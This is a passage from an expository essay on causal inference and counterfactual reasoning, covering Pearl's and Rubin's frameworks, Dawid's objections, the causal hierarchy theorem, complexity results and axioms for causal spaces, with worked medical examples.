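| Treatment does nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Treatment saves half and kills half | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose a man got the treatment and died. If the treatment does nothing, he would have died without it too. If it saves half of patients and kills the other half, he was one of those it killed, so he would have lived without it.

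Both models have the same causal graph, with one arrow from treatment to survival, and both give P(y | do(t)) = 0.5 for either treatment. Even a perfect experiment therefore could not distinguish them, which is a stronger conclusion than the data claim. Pearl's do-operator cannot express the difference either, because P(y | do(t)) describes one treatment at a time, while the models differ in how a patient's two outcomes are related. The joint distribution of the potential outcomes Y(0) and Y(1) does express it, so an ordinary probability model with more variables is enough for this question.

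A trial still limits the possibilities. Let p be the survival rate with the treatment and q the rate without it. The people whom the treatment saves all live if treated, so their share is at most p. They all die if untreated, so it is also at most 1 − q. And the share saved minus the share killed equals p − q, so the share saved is at least p − q. Together:

max(0, p − q) ≤ share who benefit ≤ min(p, 1 − q)

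In the coin trial this gives a range from 0 to 0.5, with one of the two models at each end. The chance that the man who died would have lived without treatment can be anything from 0 to 1.

Knowing more about each person can narrow the range. For the 850 patients, if Z influences treatment and there are no hidden influences, the recovery rates of 0.64 and 0.44 imply that between 20 and 56 per cent benefit. Applying the formula within each of the two groups defined by Z and averaging the results lowers the upper limit to 40 per cent. *Causes of Effects* (2021) gives a more general method that uses the structure of the causal graph to find such bounds.

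### Three steps, or one larger network

Pearl defines a counterfactual by means of the equations in a structural causal model. The value that Y would have had if T had been t is the value that the equations give for Y once T = t replaces the equation for T, while the person's background terms stay as they were. Since nobody usually knows those terms, the calculation takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

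1. Use what happened to update the probabilities of the background terms.
2. Replace the equation for the variable that one supposes to have been different.
3. Calculate the outcome from the altered equations and the updated terms.

Treated patients with Z = 0 had a recovery rate of 0.5, and 180 of them did not recover. In the equations from section 3, a patient recovers if a random number e3, between 0 and 1, is below the recovery rate for her Z and T. Each of these 180 patients therefore had an e3 of at least 0.5. Without the treatment her rate would have been 0.25, so she still would not have recovered. The other four treated patients who did not recover had Z = 1, and the same reasoning gives the same answer for them.

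But this answer depends on an arbitrary choice in the equations. Suppose instead that untreated patients with Z = 0 recover if e3 is above 0.75. A quarter of them still recover, and the data from records and trials would be the same. But half of the 180 patients, those whose e3 is above 0.75, would have recovered without the treatment. If we make the same change for patients with Z = 1, so that untreated ones recover if e3 is above 0.2, all four would have recovered without it too. The number of the 184 patients who would have done better untreated can therefore be anything from 0 to 94.

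Alexander Balke and Pearl found a way to do the three steps at once in 1994. The first step can be awkward, because background terms that start out independent usually become dependent once we know an outcome that they both influence. The outcome is a collider. Balke and Pearl avoided storing these dependences by drawing the network twice, once for what happened and once for what might have happened, with the same background terms feeding both copies. In the second copy of this "twin network", somebody has set the treatment. For the patient with Z = 0, the answer is

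P(Y\* = 1 | Z = 0, T = 1, Y = 0, T\* = 0)

where the star marks the second copy. This is ordinary conditioning in an ordinary Bayesian network. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* proposes something similar for influence diagrams, which are charts of a decision problem. It duplicates the decisions and whatever responds to them.

The copy in Lattimore and Rohde's recipe shared only parameters with the records, whereas a twin network also shares the facts about one patient. Balke and Pearl expressed counterfactuals through conditioning alone in 1994, although someone still has to supply the equations that go into the network. A 2021 paper quoted by Mlodozeniec and colleagues nevertheless says that counterfactuals "cannot be expressed through probabilistic conditioning alone".

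### Which chances stay the same

To get a definite answer, a modeller has to decide which of the chance influences on the outcome would have been the same. Mlodozeniec and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who had a headache before an exam. She took a dose T of aspirin, the headache lasted Y hours, and she doesn't remember how bad it was at first. Would a larger dose, T\*, have ended it in time? If everything except the dose would have been the same, including the noise ε in their equation for the duration, Y = (Z^b / T^c) × ε, then the severity Z and the noise cancel:

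Y\* = (Z^b / T\*^c) × ε = Y × (T / T\*)^c

With c = 1, doubling the dose would have shortened a 3-hour headache to 1.5 hours. We can calculate this without knowing how severe the headache was.

If we assume that only the severity would have been the same, the noise gets a new random value and the answer is a probability distribution over durations. We first have to infer the severity from the actual duration and dose. With the noise levels in the simulation from section 1, and a headache about as long as expected for her dose, doubling the dose gives a median duration of 1.5 hours and a 95 per cent chance of a duration between about 1.3 and 1.7 hours.

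The right calculation depends on what the noise represents. If it reflects the friend's weight or age, it would have been the same with a different dose. If it reflects small differences in how much aspirin a tablet contains, there is no reason to expect the same error in another tablet. Mlodozeniec and colleagues object that the usual definition of a counterfactual keeps all the noise the same. That seems a minor restriction, since a follower of Pearl can give the second tablet its own noise term and get the same spread.

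A more serious difficulty is that different equations can fit the same data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a second one:

Y = (Z^b / T^c) × ε^s

where s is 1 for doses above one unit and −1 for doses below it. In their model ε and 1/ε have the same distribution, so both equations imply the same probabilities for every severity, dose and duration. Now measure the dose in tablets, and suppose that the friend took three quarters of a tablet. With a headache as bad as hers, that dose typically leaves 2.5 hours of pain, but she had 3 hours, which is 1.2 times as long. With 1.5 tablets, the typical duration would be 1.25 hours. By the original equation she would have been just as unlucky, and the headache would have lasted 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5 hours. By the second equation her bad luck turns into good luck, and it would have lasted 1.25 / 1.2 = 1.04 hours. If both doses are on the same side of one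 tablet, the equations agree.

In the second equation, people who respond badly to a low dose respond well to a high one. This could happen, though the equation looks contrived. Even an experiment that assigned doses at random could not rule it out.

### Dawid's objection and the replies

In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (*Journal of the American Statistical Association*, 2000), Dawid argued that statisticians do not need potential outcomes and that it is doubtful whether such outcomes exist. Anyone who writes down the pair Y(0), Y(1) for a patient assumes that both outcomes are settled before anybody chooses a treatment.

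Dawid and Senn (2023) restate the objection in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. They say that the pair of potential outcomes makes sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine the whole future. Even then, they argue, it is hard to account for a doctor who is free to decide, or for events after the treatment. Nobody would know enough to predict both outcomes either, so doctors would still have to work with probabilities.

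The objection also matters in practice. We can learn the distributions of Y(1) and Y(0) from a trial, but not how the two are linked. The average effect doesn't depend on the link, and in the coin trial it is zero under both models. The variance of the effect across patients does depend on it. That variance is 0 if the treatment does nothing and 1 if it saves half and kills half, so a statistician who reports it is relying on an assumption about the link. Dawid's own method, which uses the regime indicator F, gives the average effect without using the pair Y(1) and Y(0).

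The journal printed several replies with the article. Pearl's answer, as he put it in his 2001 paper, is that an untestable idea can still help us reach a testable result. For example, we define an average in terms of a whole distribution, yet we can estimate it without knowing the distribution. Pearl remarked that if Bernoulli had been as cautious as Dawid, someone else would have had to introduce the notion of a distribution.

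This is a good defence of the derivation in section 2, where potential outcomes appear in the first line and are gone by the last. It doesn't help with the share of patients who benefit, because both potential outcomes remain in that expression. For such questions, Pearl can give only a range unless he adds an assumption. But a court may still have to decide whether a drug killed a particular man. That depends on his outcomes with and without the drug, and the average effect doesn't settle it.

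James Robins and the epidemiologist Sander Greenland replied that potential outcomes don't require a deterministic universe. According to Beckers's *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), they gave each patient a probability of recovery under each treatment and assumed that the two outcomes are independent given those probabilities. Dawid had briefly suggested a similar approach in the article they were replying to, for the case where a model contains every relevant fact about the patient.

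### Forty-nine saved and twenty-one killed

The dispute revived when Pearl and Scott Mueller argued that doctors should base treatment decisions on the outcomes a patient would have with and without treatment. In *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) they imagine a drug for a deadly disease. In a randomised trial, 49 per cent of patients survive with the drug and 21 per cent without it, and the rates are the same for men and women. In a later survey of people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 70 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women took it. Among the men, 70 per cent survived with or without the drug. Among the women, 27 per cent of those who took it survived, compared with 70 per cent of those who didn't.

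Combined with the trial, the survey determines the share of patients who benefit, despite its confounding. Men who chose the drug and survived make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of all men. The trial showed that exactly 49 per cent survive if all men take the drug, so none of the men who avoided it would have survived on it. Men who avoided the drug and survived make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 per cent, which is also the share who survive if no men take it, so none of the men who chose the drug would have survived without it. Out of 100 men, the drug would save 49 and kill 21.

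Women who chose the drug and survived make up only 19 per cent of all women. The other 30 per cent who survive on the drug in the trial must be the women who avoided it when given the choice, all of whom would have survived on it. The drug therefore saves 28 women in 100 and kills none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take it without hesitation, while a man has a reason for concern that the trial alone does not reveal.

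The data usually narrow the answer only to a range, whose general bounds Jin Tian and Pearl had worked out in 2000. These bounds also depend on the assumption that a drug acts on people who choose it exactly as it acts on people who receive it in a trial. Mueller and Pearl admit that clinicians rarely take this for granted.

Dawid and the clinical-trials statistician Senn called the approach "dangerously misguided". Suppose a doctor takes "first, do no harm" to mean that she should treat only if the chance of benefit is more than three times the chance of harm. She withholds the drug from men, because 0.49 is less than 3 × 0.21 = 0.63, and 21 men in 100 survive instead of 49. In general, giving each patient the treatment with the higher recovery rate among similar patients produces the most recoveries possible, so a rule that uses the same information but leads to different decisions results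 in more deaths.

That arithmetic is correct, but Mueller and Pearl's example contains a way around it. If the doctor asks each man whether he would want the drug and follows his answer, 70 in 100 survive. Dawid and Senn point out that this needs no counterfactuals. Among men who want the drug, 70 per cent survive with it and none without it, and the figures are reversed for the others. These are effects of actions in two groups, and Dawid and Senn's usual rule gives the right decision for each. The counterfactual analysis adds a reason to look for such groups, because it shows that the drug kills some men and that finding out which ones would be valuable.

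Dawid and Senn also doubt that anyone could combine a real trial with a real survey in this way, because the people in both would have to be alike, even in which treatments they want. They cite the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, in which some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen, under nearly identical protocols. Yet the patients in the two parts differed markedly at the start, and patients taking lumiracoxib had different outcomes in the two parts.

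The remaining disagreement is about whether a death that the doctor causes is worse than one that she fails to prevent. Anyone who thinks so cares about both potential outcomes. In the coin trial, such a doctor would not object to the treatment if it does nothing, but would refuse to give it if it saves half the patients and kills the other half. She can't learn from the trial which is true.

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, argue that preferences that depend on what would have happened under the other choice can lead to nonsense. A player must choose between a gun with six chambers and one with seven, each with one bullet. Suppose he values being saved by choosing the seven-chamber gun half as much as being saved by choosing the six-chamber gun, and that the outcomes with the two guns are independent. The chance that only the seven-chamber gun would have spared him is 6/7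 × 1/6 = 6/42, which he counts as 3/42. The chance that only the six-chamber gun would have spared him is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. Under these preferences he should pick the six-chamber gun, which is more likely to kill him. Gelman and Mikhaeil propose counting the spin of the cylinder as part of the treatment and applying the preferences to his chances of survival instead of to fixed outcomes.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply with the same numbers in another setting. A judge can release an arrested person or demand cash bail. Five sixths of those released are not rearrested before trial, compared with six sevenths of those given cash bail. If each person's outcomes under the two decisions are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14 per cent of people and causes one for 12 per cent. A judge who thinks it worse for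 the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could reasonably prefer release. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences obey the standard axioms of rational choice if they are defined over complete sets of potential outcomes, but can violate them if they are defined only over what actually happens.

So it is consistent to care about counterfactual harm, though acting on this concern can lead to more deaths and requires information that trials usually can't provide. Koch and colleagues note that the expected value of a decision can be calculated from the separate distributions of Y(0) and Y(1) only if the preferences are a sum of one term for each potential outcome. The preferences of the doctor who won't treat in the coin trial can't be written as such a sum.

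### Outcomes that nothing settles in advance

Pearl's three steps work only if the direct causes and the background terms together determine every outcome. If a model's causes leave an outcome partly to chance, Pearl adds a "response variable", which specifies a person's outcome under each possible setting of its causes. For treatment and survival, this variable has four values, which are the columns of the table for the coin trial. Beckers objects that the variable may not correspond to anything real.

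Suppose a screen shows the number rolled on a die, and the face of the die is the most detailed description there is. A model records only whether the die shows a six. If it doesn't, the model doesn't determine which of the other five numbers the screen shows. To make the model deterministic, we would need a second variable that specifies which of the five it is. Pearl's framework allows every combination of values, so a six with the second variable at 2 and a six with it at 4 would have to be different situations. But there is only one way to roll a six, so the second variable is an invention, even though the die fully determines the screen.

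The obvious reply is to include the die's face in the model. Beckers accepts that this works for the die but says nobody has a non-circular rule for choosing the right variables. Nobody has even decided which detailed states of the world count as instances of causes such as inflation or civil war.

Beckers proposes a definition of counterfactuals for models in which causes can leave an outcome to chance, provided that the models include every cause. An outcome keeps its observed value unless its direct causes would have been different, in which case it is drawn again with its ordinary probability given the new causes. If a gambler bets on tails and the coin lands heads, she would have won by betting on heads, because her bet is not a cause of how the coin lands. In the medical trial, the treatment is a direct cause of survival, so if nothing else affects survival, the man who died would have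 had a 0.5 chance of surviving without it. If Z and the treatment are the only causes of recovery, then of the 184 patients who did not recover, on average 180 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.8, or about 48, would have recovered without treatment.

This amounts to assuming that Y(0) and Y(1) are independent given all the causes, as Dawid, Robins and Greenland had suggested. Beckers proves that this assumption selects exactly one of the many structural causal models that fit the same probabilities, so it gives a single number where Pearl's approach gives a range. Beckers sees this as a compromise that combines Dawid's view that outcomes need not be settled in advance with Pearl's view that counterfactuals have answers.

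The definition can give the wrong answer if the model omits a cause. If the model of Mueller and Pearl's men includes the drug as the only cause of survival, the definition implies that the drug saves 0.49 × 0.79, or 39 per cent, of them. The trial and the survey together show that it saves 49 per cent. The figures differ because the model omits whatever makes some men avoid the drug. If we add each man's own preference as a stand-in for it, the definition gives the correct figures of 49 per cent saved and 21 per cent killed. Beckers says that the method is practical only where people can establish that no cause is missing, as with computer programs and some manufacturing processes. Doctors can rarely do that for a patient, so they usually have only the bounds.

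## Theorems on what causal language adds, 2020 to 2026

The two models of the coin trial predicted the same result for every experiment but gave different answers about whether the man who died would have lived without treatment. That pair was invented, and such pairs might be rare for real systems. Elias Bareinboim and Juan Correa of Columbia University, with Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard of Stanford, proved that almost every causal model has a counterpart that matches it on every experiment but differs on some counterfactual. Other theorems from the same years concern how hard it is to reason with causal statements, and several of these support the view that probability is enough.

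### Three languages

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a formal language for each of Pearl's three kinds of question. In all three, a sentence compares sums and products of probabilities, or combines such comparisons using "and", "or" and "not". The languages differ only in which events can appear in those probabilities.

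| Language | Events it allows | Example of a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Values of the observed variables | P(T = 1, Y = 1) = P(T = 1) P(Y = 1) |
| Interventional | Also values after somebody sets some variables | P(Y(1) = 1) = 3/4 |
| Counterfactual | Also combinations of values under different settings | P(Y(1) = 1, Y(0) = 0) ≥ 0.2 |

Every such sentence is true or false in a given structural causal model. To find the probability of an event, one replaces the equation of any variable that an intervention sets, then adds up the probabilities of the background values for which the equations produce the event. For a counterfactual sentence, one solves several altered sets of equations for each background value and adds up the probabilities of the values for which all the events occur.

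Adding grammar to a language does not always let it express more. Mossé, Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?*, use a standard test, by which one language is at least as expressive as another if every sentence of the other has a counterpart in it that is true in exactly the same models. By this test, allowing one supposition to be nested inside another adds nothing to the counterfactual language. For example, one can ask how a patient would do if she took a drug but her blood pressure were what it would have been without the drug. This question always has a counterpart that uses no nesting.

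Two models that agree on every observational sentence but disagree on an interventional one are enough to show that the interventional language adds something. Both papers use a pair adapted from Pearl. Let U1 and U2 be fair coins. In one model, T = U1 and Y = U2, so treatment has no effect.

| U1 | U2 | T | Y | Y if somebody sets T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
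| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In both models, each combination of T and Y has probability 1/4, so the same observational sentences are true in both. But P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)) is 1/2 in the plain model and 3/4 in the rival model. In the rival model, the treatment helps only people with U1 = 0 and U2 = 1, who never take it without an intervention.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and his co-authors say that one level of the hierarchy collapses to a lower one, for a given model, if every model that agrees with that model on all the lower-level sentences also agrees with it on all the higher-level ones. They prove, in their causal hierarchy theorem, that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has a collapse with probability zero. The theorem covers models without cycles that have finitely many observed variables, each taking finitely many values.

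One half of the proof covers the observational and interventional levels, where the theorem has no exceptions. If some variable in the true model influences another, one can build a rival model in which a single hidden factor determines every observed variable and none of them influences another. For the 850 patients, the hidden factor would have eight values, one for each cell of the table, with probabilities taken from the counts. This rival reproduces the table exactly, but setting the treatment in it changes nobody's recovery, so 466 of the 850 patients, or 55 per cent, recover either way. If Z influences treatment, the recovery rates are 64 and 44 per cent. If no variable in the true model influences another, the rival instead includes an effect that doesn't show in the observational data, as in the table above.

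For the interventional and counterfactual levels, the idea is to make a small change that no experiment can detect. Suppose a trial includes all four types of patient from the coin trial table, and we replace 1 per cent of all patients, drawn from those who live either way, and another 1 per cent, drawn from those who die either way, with equal numbers of patients who live only if treated and patients who live only if untreated. The survival rates with and without treatment don't change, but the share of patients whom the treatment saves rises by one percentage point.

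Either this exchange or its reverse is possible unless everybody or nobody survives under one of the treatments. The theorem's "almost" refers to these exceptions. The shares of the four types add up to one, so every possible trial corresponds to a point in a tetrahedron with one type at each corner. The exceptions lie on four of its six edges. Edges have no volume, so a randomly chosen point falls on one with probability zero. The two models of the coin trial are the midpoints of the other two edges.

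The systems people encounter aren't drawn at random, though, and engineers try to build exceptional ones. If experiments show that a lamp lights whenever its switch is on and never otherwise, we can infer that the lit lamp would have stayed dark had the switch been off. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), by Ibeling and Icard, notes that any fully deterministic model produces a collapse of this kind. The paper also proves a version of the theorem that replaces "measure zero" with a topological notion of smallness and allows infinitely many variables. In this version, causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a negligible set of models. That makes it harder to defend a causal assumption on the ground that it excludes only a negligible set.

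Bareinboim and his co-authors conclude from the theorem that answering a question at one level requires knowledge at that level or higher. That knowledge can be a causal graph instead of data. Given a graph, the do-calculus can often derive causal effects from observational data.

The theorem makes the data claim a general result. It also supports the language claim, because no set of observational sentences, however large, determines the truth of all interventional sentences. Dawid's objection to potential outcomes was that no experiment reveals how they are linked, so he could accept the theorem's claim about counterfactuals without changing his position.

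The theorem does not support the necessity claim. In its definitions, even P(Y(1) = 1) is the total probability of a set of background values, which is an ordinary event. The theorem compares languages about one fixed list of variables, whereas the enlarged models of Dawid, Lattimore and Rohde, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues add variables to the list. Once the list includes the regime indicator F, P(Y = 1 | F = do(1)) is an observational sentence. The theorem then applies to the longer list, but it shows only that the new observational sentences don't determine what would happen if somebody set F, which is not the question at issue.

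Bareinboim and his co-authors quote Pearl's remark that he once thought "probabilities could express every aspect of human knowledge, even causality" but found that they can't. Their theorem confirms this if he meant the probabilities of observed variables.

### A question that changes level

An example at the end of the same paper shows how much depends on the list. Of every 160 patients, 40 choose a human doctor and 120 choose an AI system. The survival rates are invented.

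| | Human doctor | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who chose it | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Everybody, if assigned to it | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Those who would choose the human, if assigned to it | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Those who would choose the AI, if assigned to it | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The AI does better in hospital records, and the human doctor does better in a randomised trial. The best policy is to give each patient the option they would not have chosen. This saves 152 of the 160, compared with 150 if everybody sees the human doctor. Bareinboim and his co-authors classify the last two rows as counterfactual because those rows combine what a patient would choose with what would happen under the other choice.

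A hospital could still learn those rows from an experiment by asking each patient which option he or she prefers, recording the answer and then tossing a coin to decide which one the patient gets. Once the stated preference is included as a variable, the rows become effects of actions in two groups of patients, as with Mueller and Pearl's men who wanted the drug. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a way of randomising that takes account of what an agent first intended to do, so that the agent can learn policies like this one. The work still organises its subject by the three levels. No such question would help with the man who died in the coin trial, because his case involves outcomes under two treatments and he could receive only one.

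### Translating causal claims into claims about an urn

Mossé, Ibeling and Icard asked how hard it is to determine whether a list of causal claims can all be true together, a question about difficulty instead of information. Many questions take this form, because a conclusion follows from some assumptions exactly when the assumptions and the denial of the conclusion can't all be true. For example, to determine whether the front-door formula follows from a set of assumptions about smoking, one can check whether those assumptions can all be true while the formula is false.

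They proved that one can translate any such list into a list of purely probabilistic claims that can all be true together exactly when the causal ones can. For a two-variable example, suppose a drug company claims that 70 per cent of patients would recover if everybody were treated, that 60 per cent would recover if nobody were treated, and that at most 5 per cent would recover with the drug but not without it.

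1. Choose an order for the variables, in which later ones can't influence earlier ones. Here treatment T comes before recovery Y.
2. List every complete description of a patient, meaning the value that each variable would take under each intervention in the claims. With two variables and two interventions, do(T = 1) and do(T = 0), there are 16 descriptions.
3. Cross out the impossible ones. In 12 of the 16, somebody sets T to one value and it takes the other. The remaining four are the familiar types: recovers either way, only if treated, only if untreated, or not at all.
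4. Replace each remaining description with a colour of ball in an urn, say red, blue, green and white in that order, and rewrite the claims.

The company's claims become:

P(red or blue) = 0.7

P(red or green) = 0.6

P(blue) ≤ 0.05

Subtracting the second line from the first gives P(blue) − P(green) = 0.1, so at least 10 per cent of the balls are blue. No urn fits the company's claims, so they contradict each other. Putting recovery before treatment doesn't help, because the drug could then have no effect on recovery, only red and white balls would remain, and the first two claims would conflict. If the company had said 15 per cent, an urn with 55 red balls, 15 blue, 5 green and 25 white would fit. That urn also gives a structural causal model, in which a ball is drawn for each patient and the equation for Y gives recovery as a function of the ball's colour and the treatment.

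If the claims also include ordinary probabilities, such as the share of patients who take the drug and recover, then "do nothing" counts as a third intervention. There are then 64 descriptions, of which eight survive. Step 3 also needs a rule that if two interventions leave all the earlier variables with the same values, and neither sets the later variable, that variable must have the same value under both. A patient who takes the drug unprompted must therefore have the same outcome as she would if somebody gave it to her. This is the consistency assumption of the potential-outcomes approach, and the translation enforces it by crossing out the rows that violate it.

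Writing out every description is impractical for larger problems, since ten two-valued variables and ten interventions give 2¹⁰⁰ of them. But Mossé and colleagues showed that if the claims can all be true, they are true in some model that uses no more descriptions than the length of the list of claims. So if someone guessed a suitable order and a short list of descriptions, a computer could check the guess quickly.

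Deciding whether a set of claims can all be true is NP-complete if the claims may only compare probabilities or sums of them. This means that the problem belongs to NP, the class of problems where a proposed solution can be checked quickly even if finding one may take very long, and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. If the claims may also contain products or conditional probabilities, the problem is complete in the same sense for the class ∃ℝ, whose standard problem is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Both results hold for probabilistic claims and for causal claims, including counterfactual ones.

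The translation preserves whether the claims can all be true together, but not what they mean. The claims about the urn concern colours, and no sentence about the observed T and Y is true in exactly the same models as P(Y(1) = 1) = 0.7. Mossé and colleagues prove in one paper that the causal language expresses more than the probabilistic one and that reasoning in it is no harder. The translation uses causal knowledge in step 3, where someone has to know which descriptions to cross out.

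That counts against the necessity claim, because ordinary probability with enough extra events can decide what follows from causal assumptions. It weakens the usefulness claim only a little, because these results concern the worst case as problems grow, and don't measure how long a person takes or how many mistakes she makes. Mossé and colleagues add that finding reasonable assumptions and translating them into a formal language can be hard work in itself.

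### When a sum sign makes a difference

The languages that Mossé and colleagues studied have no summation sign, so one must write out every term of the adjustment formula. There are two terms for a single two-valued variable Z, but 2²⁰, or more than a million, for 20 such variables. Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty relative to its length, so a problem may look easier when the notation makes it longer.

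Van der Zander, Bläser and Liśkiewicz (2023), in *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality*, therefore added the sign Σ. With it, a whole causal graph fits into a short formula. For example, "treatment does not influence Z" becomes

Σ (P(z | do(t)) − P(z))² = 0, summing over t and z

since squares add up to zero only if each of them is zero. With both Σ and products, they found that the observational and interventional problems are complete for a new class, succ∃ℝ. It resembles ∃ℝ, except that the system of equations may be exponentially larger than its description. For counterfactuals they showed only that the problem is at least as hard. *On Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning with Summation Operators* (2024), by Ibeling, Icard and Mossé, closed the gap for sums over a fixed range of values, once more by reducing causal claims to probabilistic ones.

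The levels do appear to differ in complexity if one keeps Σ and forbids multiplying probabilities. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander, Bläser and Liśkiewicz, 2024) gives the results in the third row below. Each class in that row contains the one before it, and computer scientists generally expect the classes to be different.

| Claims may contain | Observational | Interventional | Counterfactual |
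|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, written out | NP | NP | NP |
| Sums and products, written out | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ |
| Sums with Σ, no products | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXP |
| Sums with Σ, and products | succ∃ℝ | succ∃ℝ | succ∃ℝ |

Σ makes even the observational problem in the third row harder. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) explains that Σ lets a short claim count all the ways to make a logical formula true, and counting solutions is harder than finding one. Interventions add further difficulty because Mossé's translation lists every intervention that appears in the claims, and a single Σ over the settings of 20 binary variables would require it to list about a million. When the language also allows products, reasoning about probabilities alone is already so hard that adding causal claims makes it no harder.

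So causal language is computationally harder only in the third row, which excludes most of what researchers do. The adjustment formula multiplies P(y | t, z) by P(z), and the front-door formula multiplies three probabilities. Both belong in the bottom row, where the levels are equally hard. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) examines how hard the problems are when only small models are allowed.

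### Turning potential outcomes into equations

The formal languages also made it possible to settle a dispute between followers of Rubin and followers of Pearl over whether their frameworks are equivalent. Pearl has written that a theorem in one framework is a theorem in the other. Other writers reply that this is true only in a weak sense, because the comparison leaves out the parts of Rubin's approach that don't translate easily into Pearl's terms. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a survey of open problems, calls the frameworks formally equivalent "under some common assumptions". *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) identifies those assumptions.

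In their version of Rubin's framework, a model consists of a population and a list of potential outcomes, with a value for each unit. The researcher chooses what goes on the list. A structural causal model, by contrast, yields a value for every variable under every possible intervention, and these values always obey two rules:

- Composition: if a patient would have Y = y and Z = z, then also setting Y to y leaves Z at z. Consistency is a special case.
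- Reversibility: if setting Z to z gives Y = y, and setting Y to y gives Z = z, then Y is y when nobody sets either.

Ibeling and Icard proved that a structural model can reproduce a list of potential outcomes exactly when the list can be extended to cover every intervention without breaking either rule. A list can obey both rules and still fail this test. Suppose a thermostat controls a heater. Turning the heater on makes the room warm, and turning it off makes the room cold. Making the room warm turns the heater off, and making it cold turns the heater on. These four potential outcomes don't contradict one another, but no outcome can be added for the case where nobody intervenes. If the heater were on, the room would be warm, so the heater would be off. If it were off, the room would be cold, so the heater would be on. No structural model with only these two variables therefore fits the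 list.

The obvious remedy is to distinguish the heater now from the heater in ten minutes. Ibeling and Icard proved that a similar remedy always exists: every list of potential outcomes, including one that breaks the rules, is a coarse summary of a more detailed model that obeys them. They suggest that violations arise when variables lump together details that matter. Gelman's complaint about do(weight) fits this diagnosis. Suppose a man who exercises weighs 80 kilos and has normal blood pressure, and an illness that left him at 80 kilos would raise his blood pressure. If we count the illness as "setting his weight to 80", we have set his weight to the value it already had and yet changed his blood pressure, which breaks composition. The violation disappears if the model records fat and muscle separately.

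Researchers who avoid structural models use composition too, often without naming it. The drug lottery from section 3 includes patients who would accept the drug if offered it. To get from the effect of the offer on such a patient to the effect of the drug, one has to equate her recovery if offered the drug with her recovery if offered it and also made to take it. This step is composition, and one needs it before one can drop the offer by assuming that it affects recovery only through the drug.

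Converting a potential-outcome model into structural equations can add counterfactuals that the original model left out. Many followers of Rubin hold that there is "no causation without manipulation", so a model of the 850 patients might list Y(0) and Y(1) but not what would happen if somebody changed a patient's sex. Any structural model that reproduces the list will also specify that outcome, and different structural models can specify it differently. Ibeling and Icard regard the dispute over which interventions make sense as important for method but inessential to the theory, since one can ignore the extra counterfactuals. Converting a structural model into potential outcomes preserves its probabilities, because every outcome it specifies can be listed as a potential outcome. If one admits only lists that cover every intervention and obey both composition and reversibility, the two frameworks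 allow exactly the same joint distributions of potential outcomes.

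## Axioms that extend probability theory to causes, 2022 to 2026

A structural model always obeys composition and reversibility. Several recent proposals make weaker assumptions. Their aim is to represent causes, which the probabilities of observed variables leave out, with a small, precise addition to probability theory.

The causal axioms extend those Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. He defined a probability space as a set of possible outcomes, a collection of events (sets of outcomes) and a probability for each event. His axioms require that no probability is negative, that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up, and that the whole set of outcomes has probability one. They do not cover what happens when someone intervenes.

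### A distribution for every setting

Park, Schölkopf and colleagues (2023), in *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality*, add one ingredient, a family of distributions that they call causal kernels. Every group of variables has a kernel. It takes the values that somebody might impose on the group and returns the distribution of the whole system afterwards. A probability space together with its kernels is a causal space, and the kernels must obey two axioms:

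1. If nobody sets anything, the distribution stays as it was.
2. If somebody sets a group of variables, those variables have the imposed values with probability one.

Two trick coins, thrown together, show the same side 90 per cent of the time. Two heads has probability 0.45, as does two tails, and each of the two mixed results has probability 0.05. If somebody lays coin 1 down heads up, axiom 2 moves all the probability to the two results in which coin 1 shows heads, but it does not determine how they share it. If somebody lays down both coins, the result is certain. The axioms therefore leave four numbers open, one for each way of laying down a single coin, and each row of this table gives values that the axioms allow.

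| | Coin 2 heads, after setting coin 1 to heads / tails | Coin 1 heads, after setting coin 2 to heads / tails |
|---|---|---|
| Coin 1 drives coin 2 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Coin 2 drives coin 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.1 |
| A hidden magnet drives both | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Each drives the other | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 |

The undisturbed coins behave identically in all four cases. Ortega had already pointed out in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014), using an earlier kind of causal space built on trees, that one probability space generally fits several causal spaces that contradict one another.

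An intervention can also be random. If somebody sets coin 1 by tossing an ordinary coin, the new distribution is the average of the two kernels. With the hidden magnet, each of the four results then has probability 0.25. In the new distribution, conditioning on coin 1 gives the same answer as setting it. Park and colleagues prove that this holds after any intervention, which is why a randomised trial can estimate an effect from a conditional probability.

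### What the kernels cover, and what they cost

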